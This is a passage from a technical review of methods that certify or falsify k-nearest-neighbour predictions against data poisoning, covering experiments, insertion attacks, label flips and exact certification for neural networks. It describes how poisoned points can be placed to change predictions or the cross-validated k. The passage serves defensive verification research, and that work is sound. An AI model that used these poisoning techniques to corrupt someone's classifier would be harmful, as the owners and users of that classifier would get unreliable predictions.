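Li and colleagues don't specify the order in which the program tries the removal sets. The order makes no difference when a search finishes without finding a witness, because the program has to test every set. At large n the program can't test every set before the time limit, so the order determines whether it finds a witness.

Suppose n = 180, k = 1 is the only candidate, the 90 points nearest the input are stars, and the next 91 are triangles. The label changes only if R contains all 90 stars. A program that tries sets of 90 points from the nearest 181 in random order has about one chance in 10⁵³ of finding a witness at each attempt. A program that removes the nearest stars instead finds a witness with its first set of 90.

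Su and colleagues rank the training points that have the predicted label by distance from the input, then remove them in chunks, nearest first, until the prediction changes. This search succeeded for every kNN input in their tests on two text datasets. It always succeeds once it has removed enough points, because their classifier doesn't choose k again after a removal and the search has no limit n on removals.

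When at most n points can be removed and cross-validation chooses k, a good first set to try is still R*, the n points with label y that are nearest to the input. Removing R* changes the vote at every candidate k where some removal of n points can change it. To see this, take such a k and consider the k + n points nearest to the input. If at least n of them have label y, R* removes n of these, which is the most harmful removal, so y loses. If fewer than n have label y, R* removes them all, and none of the k voters then has label y.

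A single rerun without R* therefore gives a lot of information. If cross-validation then chooses a k where the vote can fail, R* is a witness. If the label is still y, cross-validation has chosen a k at which no removal of n points can change the vote, and any witness has to move k somewhere else. When the vote can fail at every candidate, R* is certain to be a witness. (All of this assumes that the vote test breaks ties as the classifier does.)

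In the eleven-point example, with n = 1 and ties between candidates going to the smaller k, R* for an input at 3 is the triangle at 3.5. This is a witness, so the search ends after the first rerun. For an input at 0, R* is the triangle at −2. Without it, cross-validation still chooses k = 3, where one removal can't change the vote, so the search has to find a point whose removal makes cross-validation choose k = 1.

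A program can rank the training points by how much removing each one lowers the difference between the number of errors at k = 1 and at k = 3. This difference is 3 on the full set. Removing the triangle at 104.8 brings it down to −1 and removing the one at 3.5 brings it to 0, while every other removal leaves it at 2 or 3. The program would therefore try 104.8 first. The ranking takes one update per training point and doesn't depend on the input, so a user can reuse it for other inputs. Distance from the input doesn't help, since 104.8 is only the eighth-nearest point.

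The ranking is only a guide, because the effects of removals don't add up. Removing only the triangle at 104.8 lowers the difference by 4, and removing only the one at 200 leaves it unchanged. Removing both lowers it by 2, to 1, and k returns to 3.

A local search could account for such interactions by changing a few points at a time. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained by gradient descent. Its search starts from the best attack found so far, swaps a few poisoned points for clean ones, and retrains many candidate models in parallel. For kNN, the incremental cross-validation could replace the retraining, and the search would try to reduce the error difference.

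Searching for points to insert is harder than searching for points to remove. With n = 1 there are only |T| removals to try, while an inserted point can go anywhere. *Training-Time Attacks against K-nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2023) proves that computing an optimal insertion attack is NP-hard even when k = 1 and the attacker inserts a single point, and gives a greedy algorithm for general k and multiple inserted points.

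Li and colleagues' program falsified 23% of the MNIST inputs at n = 180, although it could search only a tiny fraction of the removal sets. Either witnesses are common for these inputs or the implementation tries promising sets early. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

### What the time limit leaves undecided

Li and colleagues limit their program to 1,800 seconds per input. Even if each update took a hundredth of a second, the program could check only 180,000 removal sets in that time, usually far fewer than the reduced list contains at n = 180.

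The limit can also matter at n = 1. On MNIST, removing one image influences about 6,000 others on average. If the quick check settles 90% of these, as it does for test inputs at n = 1, each update reclassifies about 600 images, which is 1% of the work of a full cross-validation. At 30 minutes for a full run, an update takes 18 seconds, so the program could test about 100 removal sets within the limit. If one removal is enough to change the vote at k = 6,000, there are at least 6,001 sets to test. This rough estimate could explain why the program left 10% of the MNIST inputs undecided at n = 1.

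The updates for different removal sets are independent, so a program could run them in parallel. Li and colleagues used a single thread. More computing time or a better search order can change an "unknown" verdict to "certified" or "falsified", but it can't change "certified" to "falsified" or the reverse.

Other verifiers return more than "unknown" when time runs out. Sosnin and colleagues encode the attack, the training and the test in one optimisation problem. Any solution that the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also maintains a bound on the damage that any attack could do. With a one-hour limit on a synthetic dataset of 100 points, they could prove which attack was the worst possible only for five or fewer changed labels. For six or more, they still obtained a valid bound. (Their guarantees hold for one fixed random seed, much as a kNN verdict from the search holds for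 one assignment of points to groups.)

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact robustness of a prediction is NP-complete in its setting, and presents a tool that computes lower and upper bounds instead. On a census dataset, the median lower bound was 0, but the bound was above 500 for 5% of the test points.

A kNN verifier could report a range in the same way. Repeating the quick check with different values of n gives the largest n that it can certify, and the smallest witness found so far gives an upper limit. An input that is "unknown" at n = 180 might be robust up to n = 40 and not robust from n = 200. A user who expects at most 30 poisoned points could then keep the prediction.

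## What the experiments report

Li and colleagues tested the 2022 and 2023 programs on the same six datasets. In 2023 they also ran exhaustive enumeration and the fixed-k certificate of Jia and colleagues for comparison. The 2023 program decides nearly every input, but at large thresholds almost all the results it adds to those of the 2022 program are proofs that predictions are not robust.

### Datasets and set-up

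| Dataset | What it contains | Training points | Test inputs | Classes | Features | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | flower measurements | 135 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 3 (2%) |
| Digits | handwritten numerals | 1,617 | 180 | 10 | 64 | 16 (1%) |
| HAR | smartphone recordings of human activity | 9,784 | 515 | 6 | 561 | 97 (1%) |
| Letter | letters of the alphabet | 18,999 | 1,000 | 26 | 16 | 190 (1%) |
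| MNIST | handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 36 | 180 (0.3%) |
| CIFAR10 | colour photographs | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 288 | 150 (0.3%) |

Li and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, with every whole number from 1 to a tenth of |T| as a candidate k. They produced T by inserting altered copies of randomly chosen examples, with changes to both features and labels. The number of copies was drawn at random and was no larger than n. Every method ran on a single thread. The time limit was 7,200 seconds per input for enumeration and 1,800 seconds for the other methods.

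The experiments insert random noise rather than points chosen to change a particular prediction. The verdicts are still valid, because they cover every removal set, whoever inserted the points, but the certified rates describe inputs that nobody targeted. If an attacker has changed a prediction by inserting at most n points, removing those points gives a different label, so the prediction is non-robust by definition and a sound program never certifies it.

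Li and colleagues don't report a harder test of the search, which would be to plant successful attacks and count how often the program returned "falsified" instead of "unknown". The greedy insertion algorithm of Vartanian and Rosenbaum could supply such attacks.

### Agreement with enumeration

The results on the two smallest datasets can be compared with the exact answer. Each cell below gives how many inputs were certified, falsified or left unknown, followed by the average time per input.

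| Case | Enumeration | Jia and colleagues | 2022 method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, n = 1 | 15 / 0 / 0, 49 s | 0 / 0 / 15, 1 s | 14 / 0 / 1, 1 s | 15 / 0 / 0, 1 s |
| Iris, n = 2 | 14 / 1 / 0, 3,086 s | 0 / 0 / 15, 1 s | 13 / 0 / 2, 1 s | 14 / 1 / 0, 5 s |
| Iris, n = 3 | 0 / 1 / 14, 6,721 s | 0 / 0 / 15, 1 s | 11 / 0 / 4, 1 s | 13 / 1 / 1, 120 s |
| Digits, n = 1 | 0 / 1 / 179, 7,168 s | 170 / 0 / 10, 1 s | 172 / 0 / 8, 1 s | 179 / 1 / 0, 3 s |

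Enumeration finished on Iris at n = 1 and n = 2, and the 2023 program's counts match its counts exactly. At n = 3, enumeration would need about 38 hours per input at the same pace, and it reached its limit on 14 of the 15 inputs. On Digits, it reached the limit on all but one input. The 2023 comparison therefore checks only 29 certificates against the exact answer, all on Iris.

In the 2022 slides of Li and colleagues, enumeration on Digits took 8,032 seconds at n = 1. If the two machines were equally fast, the later limit of 7,200 seconds stopped it about 14 minutes before it would have finished. In the same slides, the 2022 method has an accuracy of 96.1% on Digits at n = 1 and 93.3% on Iris at both n = 1 and n = 2.

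Accuracy is not defined, but all three figures fit a definition that counts the method as right when it certifies a robust input or leaves a non-robust one undecided. On Digits it certified 172 inputs and left the one non-robust input undecided, so it was right on 173 of 180, or 96.1%. The 2022 enumeration therefore seems to have found 179 robust inputs and one non-robust input, as the 2023 program did.

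The same calculation settles a discrepancy in the 2023 paper. Li and colleagues write in the text that the 2022 method certified 11 of the 15 Iris inputs at n = 2 and left 4 unknown, but their table lists 13 certified and 2 unknown. The slides' 93.3% is 14 out of 15, which fits 13 certified inputs and one non-robust input. The 11 and 4 in the text are the table's figures for n = 3.

The speed advantage over enumeration comes partly from how Li and colleagues ran the enumeration, repeating every cross-validation for each test input instead of reusing the chosen k. With reuse, enumeration would take about 45 seconds per input on Digits and about 206 seconds on Iris at n = 2. The 2023 program would then be about 15 times faster on Digits and 40 times faster on Iris, instead of 2,400 and 600 times.

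Certification by exhausting the search also happens mostly in these small cases. The 2023 program certified one more Iris input than the 2022 method at n = 1, one more at n = 2, two more at n = 3, and seven more on Digits. The quick check certifies nothing that the error intervals miss, so it can't account for these extra certifications. All 180 Digits inputs together took about 540 seconds, so the search took about a minute or less for each input that reached it.

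### Results at large thresholds

The next table gives the share of test inputs with each verdict at the largest n for each dataset. The two older methods never falsify, so every input they don't certify is marked unknown. Both took about a second per input.

| Dataset and n | Jia and colleagues: certified | 2022 method: certified | 2023 method: certified | 2023 method: falsified | 2023 method: unknown | 2023 method: time per input |
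|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 3 | 0% | 73.3% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 s |
| Digits, 16 | 0% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s |
| HAR, 97 | 0% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 s |
| Letter, 190 | 0% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s |
| MNIST, 180 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s |
| CIFAR10, 150 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s |

On every dataset except Iris, the 2022 and 2023 methods certify almost the same share of inputs. They differ by one input each on HAR and Letter. A search that checked every removal set could explain these two extra certificates, because the list of sets is sometimes short even at large n. On HAR, the list has only 98 sets if the vote can change only at k = 1 and changing it takes all 97 removals.

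On Digits, the 2022 method seems to certify one more input than the 2023 program. The difference could be a rounding error, since 19.0% and 1.0% don't correspond to whole numbers of inputs out of 180. The extra input could also be one that the error intervals certify but the search doesn't finish checking.

On MNIST, the quick check alone certified 75% of the inputs at n = 180, so the error intervals made no visible difference there either. This is consistent with the intervals widening as n grows.

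### Resolved is not the same as robust

Li and colleagues report that their method resolved (certified or falsified) 100% of the CIFAR10 test inputs, compared with 36.0% for the 2022 method and 10.0% for Jia and colleagues' method. The whole gain over the 2022 method comes from the 64% of predictions that the new method proved non-robust.

The two methods often lead to the same decision about which predictions to keep. On CIFAR10, a cautious user who discards unknown predictions as well as falsified ones would keep 36% of the predictions with either method.

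Falsifying a prediction is useful because it shows that even a better verifier couldn't certify it. It also gives the user a list of suspicious points to inspect, though these may not be the ones an attacker inserted.

The falsified verdicts also limit how many robust predictions the 2022 method could have missed on datasets too large for enumeration. Every robust prediction it missed is among the inputs that the 2023 program did not falsify. On CIFAR10 there are no such inputs, so the 2022 method had already certified every robust prediction. It missed one robust input out of 1,000 on Letter, at most 8 out of 515 on HAR, and at most 2% on MNIST. The error intervals are very imprecise in small constructed examples, but at these thresholds their imprecision prevented very few certificates.

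Larger thresholds can be easier to decide than small ones. On MNIST, the share of undecided inputs fell from 10% at n = 1 to 2% at n = 180, so at least 8% of the inputs were undecided at the smaller threshold and falsified at the larger one. An attacker with 180 points has far more ways to change a label, so a search is more likely to find one quickly.

### Letter and the meaning of 1%

On Letter, the 2023 program decided all 1,000 inputs in about 4 seconds each. It certified only 56 of them because the classifier is very fragile at this threshold. For each of the other 944, the program found a set of at most 190 training points whose removal changes the predicted letter.

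Part of the reason is that n = 190 is a high threshold for a dataset with 26 classes. To pass the quick check, an input's 191 nearest points must all show the same letter. If the classes are about equally common, 190 is about a quarter of the examples of one letter, whereas the thresholds for HAR and Iris are 6 or 7% of a class and those for MNIST and CIFAR10 are 3%.

The share of a class doesn't fully explain how many inputs the program falsified. That share is the same on MNIST and CIFAR10, but the program falsified 23% of the MNIST inputs and 64% of the CIFAR10 inputs, probably because photographs with different labels are much closer together in the chosen features than different handwritten digits are.

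Li and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy, so readers can't tell from their results how many certified predictions are correct. This matters most on CIFAR10, where photographs are hard to classify by the distance between simple image features.

### The comparison with the fixed-k certificate

Jia and colleagues' certificate does badly in these tests, certifying nothing on four of the six datasets at the largest n and nothing on Iris even at n = 1. But several differences complicate the comparison. The certificate also covers attacks other than removals, and Li and colleagues don't report which k they supplied to it.

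The formula can certify against at most k/2 poisoned points, so k must have been at least 360 for it to certify 61.9% on MNIST and at least 300 for 10.0% on CIFAR10. It is surprising that cross-validation would choose such large values, since kNN usually classifies MNIST best with only a few neighbours. On Iris, the formula certified nothing at n = 1, which suggests that k was 1, where it cannot certify any prediction. The comparison may therefore involve different classifiers on different datasets.

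In their own experiments, Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000 by default and measured distance by adding up the differences between features instead of using the straight-line distance. They also tested a variant of kNN that counts every neighbour within a fixed distance. Against 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, they report that its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than that of bagging, a method that trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and lets them vote. A user who fixes a large k in advance gives up choosing k by cross-validation, but poisoned data can then no longer influence predictions indirectly through the choice of k.

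Running the exact removal test at the k that cross-validation chooses from T would give a more informative comparison. The difference between its certificates and the true answers would show how often poisoned points change a prediction by changing k. Li and colleagues did not run this test. They also don't report any input that had a fixed-k certificate but that their program falsified. Such an input would show that the certificate's unsoundness matters in practice.

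### What the running times include

An input that ends as "unknown" uses the full 1,800 seconds, so a few such inputs account for most of the average time. On Iris at n = 3, one unknown input out of 15 accounts for the entire 120-second average, since the other 14 took almost no time. On MNIST, the 2% of inputs that are unknown account for 36 of the 47 seconds, and on HAR four unknown inputs account for about 14 of the 21.

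Leaving these out gives a rough time for each falsified input:

- Letter: 4 seconds
- HAR: 26 seconds
- MNIST: under a minute
- CIFAR10: about 15 minutes

CIFAR10 has eight times as many features as MNIST, so each distance takes about eight times as much arithmetic, but that explains only part of the gap in running time. At an average of 558 seconds per image, 10,000 test images would take about 65 days on one thread, or about four days if 16 cores processed different images in parallel.

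A quarter of the MNIST inputs failed the quick check at n = 180. Running a separate cross-validation for each of them, at the estimated 30 minutes each, would bring the average time to at least 450 seconds. The reported average is lower, so either the program computed the initial cross-validation once for all inputs, or the times don't include it, or it is much faster than estimated.

The 2022 figures are consistent with the explanation that work was shared across inputs. The slides by Li and colleagues report 16 minutes for MNIST and 25 minutes for CIFAR10, while the 2023 paper reports about 1 second per input for the same method on both datasets. For 10,000 inputs, 16 minutes is about 0.1 seconds each. A user with thousands of inputs can therefore expect times like the published ones, but a user with a single MNIST input that fails the quick check should also allow time for cross-validation.

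### Other limits of the evaluation

Iris has 15 test inputs, so each one accounts for 6.7 percentage points. One falsified input out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for the true rate. For the larger datasets, Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random poison or different assignments of points to groups, so the spread between runs is unknown.

The image features also affect the results, in a direction that is hard to predict. Vartanian and Rosenbaum find that kNN is vulnerable in practice and that reducing the number of features is an effective defence against inserted points. The 36 features for MNIST may therefore make its predictions more robust than raw pixels would. On CIFAR10 the features may be a handicap, since Jia and colleagues find that a pre-trained feature extractor greatly improves their certified accuracy there. The 64% falsified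 on CIFAR10 may be due more to the 288 chosen features than to kNN itself.

Some smaller inconsistencies remain. The HAR shares add up to 99.4%, which leaves about three of the 515 inputs without a verdict. The 2022 slides list Letter with 10 classes and 36 features, the same as MNIST, while the 2023 paper lists 26 classes and 16 features. The later class count must be right, since there are 26 letters.

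Nobody outside the group seems to have published a check of these numbers. Neither program appears to have public code, and the home page of Li, the first author, lists both papers without mentioning any. Replicating the results would require writing the program from the pseudocode, which does not specify the search order or the tie-breaking rules.

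## When the attacker deletes, relabels or inserts later

The removal definition applies when the poison is already in T. For other attacks, a verifier has to compare T with different collections of training sets.

| What the attacker does | Sets to consider if it happened before T arrived | Sets to consider if T is clean and it happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts up to n points | T with up to n points removed | T with up to n points added |
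| Deletes up to n points | T with up to n points added | T with up to n points removed |
| Changes up to n labels | T with up to n labels changed | T with up to n labels changed |

These six cases need only three kinds of analysis. The removal method also covers future deletions, such as when contributors withdraw their examples. Past deletions and future insertions lead to the same sets, namely every T ∪ A where A has at most n points.

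A failed check is weaker evidence of a problem for past deletions than for future insertions. A future attacker can put n mislabelled points exactly where the input is. Points deleted from a clean set were genuine, and n genuine points with the same wrong label would rarely all lie there. A prediction can therefore fail the check because of missing points that a real dataset would be unlikely to contain.

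### The vote at a fixed k

Hold k fixed and suppose an attacker will insert up to n points into T. Let y be the current label of the input x. The most harmful attack gives all n points the same rival label l and places them at x. They take the first n places in the ranking, and the k − n nearest existing points cast the remaining votes. Let c(l) be the number of those k − n points with label l. Then y survives every insertion exactly when

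c(y) > c(l) + n for every other label l.

No other insertion does more harm. If only i of the inserted points vote, then n − i more existing points vote than in the worst case. Each of them gives the rival at most one vote, which is what an inserted rival point would have given it, and y can only gain. (If an existing point also lies exactly at x, the test assumes that the inserted points rank ahead of it.)

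The test passes only if k − n points give y a lead of more than n, so k must be at least 2n + 1. At k = 5, three inserted points can always overturn a prediction. On MNIST with n = 180, k would have to be at least 361.

The vote-gap certificate of Jia and colleagues is exact when the attacker can change up to n labels. The predicted label y stays the same when it leads every other label by more than 2n votes among the k nearest points.

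The example with ten neighbours had the labels star, star, star, star, triangle, star, star, triangle, star, triangle. At k = 5 the three tests give different answers:

| Attack | Points to count | Lead that "star" needs | Largest n certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| n points inserted before T arrived | k + n nearest | more than n | 4 |
| n labels changed | k nearest | more than 2n | 1 |
| n points inserted later | k − n nearest | more than n | 2 |

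The three nearest stars outvote two inserted triangles, but a third insertion leaves only two stars voting, so "triangle" wins. The vote-gap certificate guarantees the prediction against only one insertion because it assumes that each inserted point displaces a star. In fact, the first one displaces the triangle in fifth place.

A prediction can also survive insertions better than removals. Suppose the six nearest points are three stars followed by three triangles, with k = 5 and n = 1. An inserted triangle pushes out another triangle, so "star" still wins by three votes to two. Removing a star brings in the third triangle, so "triangle" wins.

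### Why a tuned k is harder under insertion

The quick check also works for insertions if the program runs the insertion test at every candidate k, but it fails for every input when any candidate is 2n or less. Li and colleagues start their list at 1, so the check would fail even for one insertion. A user who expects at most n insertions could start the list at 2n + 1 and fix its upper end in advance. In the ten-neighbour example with n = 1 and candidates 3 and 5, "star" passes the test at both, so one insertion cannot change the prediction, whichever k cross-validation chooses.

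Error intervals can't rule out any candidate k up to n. For such a k, an attacker can make kNN classify any validation point v correctly by inserting n points with the right label at v, or wrongly by inserting n points with another label there. The interval for k therefore runs from no errors to errors on every validation point, so KSet always contains k, and the vote at k always fails the insertion test.

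As with removals, treating each validation point separately makes the bounds too loose, because the same n points can't lie at every validation point at once. On a line with leave-one-out cross-validation, one new point can become one of the k nearest neighbours of at most 2k existing points, k on each side. In the eleven-point example, k = 1 gives five errors. One insertion can change the result for up to two existing points, and the new point may itself be misclassified, so the new count lies between 3 and 8. Bounding each point separately gives a range of 0 to 12.

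Insertions can still change k from far away. The eleven points are stars at 1, 100, 101, 103 and 106.5 and triangles at −4.5, −2, 3.5, 104.8, 200 and 201. The input at 0 has the label "triangle" at k = 3. Suppose the attacker can add only triangles. This can't change the vote at k = 3, because an inserted triangle never reduces the number of triangles among the voters. But a triangle inserted at 104.9 changes the choice of k:

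| Training set | Wrong at k = 1 | Wrong at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 points | 1, 3.5, 103, 104.8, 106.5 | 1, 104.8 |
| With a triangle added at 104.9 | 1, 3.5, 103, 106.5 | 1, 103, 104.8, 104.9, 106.5 |

At k = 1, the triangles at 104.8 and 104.9 are now each other's nearest neighbours, so kNN classifies both correctly. At k = 3, the two triangles together outvote the nearby stars. Cross-validation therefore switches to k = 1, and the input takes the label of the star at 1. Adding a triangle has changed the prediction from "triangle" to "star".

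An exact method for insertions would have to search over positions as well as over points. For one insertion on a line, only finitely many positions need to be tried, because the outcome changes only when the new point becomes closer than one of the first three neighbours of a validation point or of the input, or when the new point's own nearest neighbours change order. In the eleven-point example, these changes divide the line into at most 128 intervals. Trying one position in each interval with each of the two labels takes at most 256 reruns, compared with 11 for removing one point.

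In d dimensions, the boundaries include spheres around the validation points, and the number of regions between them can grow as the number of spheres raised to the power d. With n insertions, the attacker chooses nd numbers jointly, because cross-validation depends on all the new points. For 180 insertions into the MNIST training set, with 36 features per image, the attacker chooses 6,480 numbers.

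The verifier also needs a rule for assigning new points to cross-validation groups, because a point has no influence on validation points in its own group. If the rule hashes a point's contents, an attacker could adjust the point slightly until it is assigned to a group that helps the attack. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this problem.

### The hardness of an optimal insertion

Vartanian and Rosenbaum prove an NP-hardness result for an attacker who wants kNN to give a chosen label, y⁺, to as many points as possible in a target pool. The attacker knows the training set and k, and can insert b points with label y⁺ and any features. Finding the maximum number of target points that can be given this label is NP-hard even when k = 1 and b = 1. The result does not involve cross-validation.

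For k = 1, each target point has a ball around it whose radius is the distance to its nearest training point. An inserted point that falls inside this ball becomes the target's nearest neighbour and so determines its prediction. The best place for a single insertion is therefore the position that lies in the most balls, and the proof shows that finding it is hard in general.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. It builds one ball for each vertex and one for each edge. The two vertex balls of an edge overlap, and each of them overlaps the edge ball, but no point lies in all three. It repeats each edge ball once per vertex, so leaving out an edge ball is never worthwhile. The best position then lies in every edge ball, and the vertex balls that contain it correspond to a largest set of unconnected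 vertices.

This graph problem uses one dimension per vertex, so the proof relies on there being many dimensions. Vartanian and Rosenbaum cite an algorithm by Crama, Hansen and Jaumard that solves the ball problem exactly in time proportional to m^(d+1) for m points in d dimensions. This is practical in two dimensions, but 50 balls in 32 dimensions would take on the order of 10⁵⁶ steps.

Despite the theorem, the insertion test can still verify a single prediction at fixed k exactly by counting labels, because the best place to insert points is the target itself. When k is tuned, an attacker who wants to raise the error of one candidate k has to influence many validation points with a few insertions, much as in the theorem. This suggests that the tuned problem is hard too, but the proof doesn't cover it.

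In their experiments on small synthetic datasets, with ten targets drawn from a normal distribution, the best single inserted point captured 27% of the targets in two dimensions and 100% in 32 dimensions. The limit on a point's influence that holds in one dimension therefore offers little protection in high dimensions.

The same pattern appears on real data. Vartanian and Rosenbaum attacked 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on 10,000 MNIST images and on 6,000 smartphone recordings of human activity. The attacker had 50 targets for each label. Inserting ten points, at most 0.17% of the training data, changed the predicted label of more than half of the targets on both datasets.

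Reducing MNIST to 32 features by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, made the attack 12% to 26% less effective, depending on the number of insertions. The classifier's error rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%. On the activity data, the same reduction made the attack 8% to 11% less effective but raised the error from 8.7% to 11.1%.

The algorithm behind these attacks inserts one point at a time, searching for the best position for each. If every search finishes, the attack achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/⌈k/2⌉ of the best possible score, which is 63% for k = 1 and 21% for k = 5. This kind of guarantee can show that a set of predictions is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that any prediction is robust.

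No published method seems to decide exactly whether future insertions could change a kNN prediction when cross-validation chooses k. Li and colleagues describe their ISSTA method as the only one that both certifies and falsifies the complete kNN system, but it handles removals. A verifier could still falsify many predictions by placing n points with a rival label at the input and rerunning the classifier, once for each rival label. If cross-validation then picks a k of at most 2n, the rival label is almost certain to win. Inputs with a larger k are difficult because the verifier has to rule out every way the attacker could change k.

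### Changed labels

Relabelling keeps every point in place, so the number of cases is finite, though larger than for removals. With q classes, there are C(|T|, m)(q − 1)^m ways to change exactly m labels.

Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, study an attacker who flips up to n labels in a dataset with two classes, with k fixed and odd. The attacker wants to maximise the number of points in the whole dataset that kNN misclassifies from their neighbours. The algorithm works in three steps:

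1. Divide the points at random into clusters, so that each point has a probability of at most ε of being separated from any of its k nearest neighbours.
2. In each cluster, find the best way to flip 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n labels by trying every combination.
3. Divide the n flips among the clusters by dynamic programming, which builds the best division one cluster at a time.

The expected number of misclassified points is at most ε|T| below the maximum possible. Flips in one cluster can't affect points whose neighbours are all in other clusters, so the only loss comes from points that the random division separates from a neighbour.

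The running time is |T| · 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), which is linear in the dataset's size but doubly exponential in the dimension and in k/ε. The paper reports no experiments, and the guarantee is far from practical. Even for d = 1, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the proof's upper limit on cluster size is more than 10²⁴ points, so a single cluster could contain the whole dataset, and the algorithm would have to try every combination in it. The algorithm also keeps k fixed. Its goal is close to maximising the number of leave-one-out errors, which is part of what an attacker on the choice of k would need to do, but it compares predictions with the original labels, while cross-validation uses the changed ones.

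Li and colleagues certify a single prediction against changed labels with the error intervals described earlier, adapted from removal to relabelling. Their method computes KSet, then tests for a lead of more than 2n at each k in it. It doesn't look for a witness, so it never falsifies a prediction.

The lower bound on the errors requires checking whether n changes could make the correct label y win the vote on a validation point. Li and colleagues treat this as a linear programming problem and use two quick tests to avoid calling the solver for each of up to 50,000 points. A direct count also works. If c(l) is the number of votes for label l, then y has c(y) + n votes after n changes, so each other label l has to lose at least max(0, c(l) − c(y) − n + 1) votes. The label y can win exactly when these losses add up to at most n. For example, if the vote counts are 4, 4 and 2, where y has 2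 votes and n = 2, each rival has to lose one vote, so two changes are enough.

The pseudocode's bounds leave out changes to the validation points' own labels. Adding n errors to the upper count and subtracting n from the lower count would make the bounds safe. With groups of equal size, this widens the interval by n/|T| at each end, or about 0.1 percentage points for 50 changes among 48,842 points. For 10 changes among 1,000 points, the widening is 1 percentage point at each end, and KSet could then include a candidate that the published bounds exclude.

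Li and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from research on fairness, where historical bias may have produced wrong labels:

| Dataset | What kNN predicts | Training points | n | Certified | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | salary level | 52 | 1 | 33.3% | 0.2 s |
| Student | academic performance | 649 | 1 | 60.0% | 0.2 s |
| German | credit risk | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% | 0.2 s |
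| Compas | risk of reoffending | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | 0.3 s |
| Default | loan default | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% | 2.3 s |
| Adult | earning power | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | 2.2 s |

Enumerating every relabelling was feasible only for Salary and Student, where the true shares of robust predictions are 50.0% and 70.8%. The method missed a third of the robust predictions on Salary and 15% on Student. It was 8.5 times faster than enumeration on Salary and 115 times faster on Student. For the larger datasets, nobody knows how many of the uncertified predictions are robust. On German, that could be as many as 52%.

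The method can also require the prediction to stay the same when the input changes. On Adult, the certified share falls from 76.2% to 52.5% if the prediction must not depend on the person's recorded gender, and to 43.6% if the other numerical attributes may also vary by 1% of their range. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) gives sound and complete certificates for small changes to the test input, but these don't cover poisoning because the training set stays the same.

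### What exactness costs for other models

Exact certificates for models trained by gradient descent are so far limited to very small problems. The optimisation method of Sosnin and colleagues covers attackers who change features or labels within limits and attackers who replace points with arbitrary ones. The experiments use a single linear layer and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 points. The certificate assumes that the random seed is fixed and that each poisoned point is in the same batch as the point it replaces.

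Exhaustive enumeration still works for kNN at about these sizes. The problem is difficult because every training step depends on the steps before it. Faster methods that bound each step separately certified nothing in any of these experiments.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) handles label changes on full-sized image datasets by choosing a setting that makes training simple. An infinitely wide neural network behaves like a support vector machine, a classifier that weighs training examples by their similarity to the input. The machine's parameter C limits each example's weight, and if C is small enough, every example gets the same weight whatever the labels are.

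With two classes, the prediction is then a vote among all the training points, weighted by their similarity to the input. To find the smallest attack, a program flips labels one by one, starting with those that contribute most to the current prediction, until the prediction changes. For example, contributions of 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1 add up to 9. Flipping one 3 leaves a total of 3 and flipping the other leaves −3, so changing the prediction takes two flips. Label changes can affect a k chosen by cross-validation but not the threshold for C, which depends only on the features.

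On CIFAR10, this method certifies some predictions against up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set. An earlier exact method for wide networks could handle only a few hundred training points.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certify partition ensembles, which split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. The usual certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a classifier's vote. They instead compute how many label changes each classifier can withstand, then find the fewest changes that could overturn the ensemble's prediction. With more than two classes, the first step is hard to do exactly, so they compute upper and lower bounds, which are nearly equal in their experiments. In one CIFAR10 setting, an ensemble of 10 classifiers withstood 219 label changes for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173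 for an ensemble of 1,000.

These results assume that nobody has tampered with the features, which come from networks trained without labels. The equivalence with a support vector machine is exact only at infinite width. With high probability, the outputs of a finite network and the support vector machine differ by an amount that shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, where w is the number of units in the network's narrowest layer, so a certificate may fail for an input close to the decision boundary.
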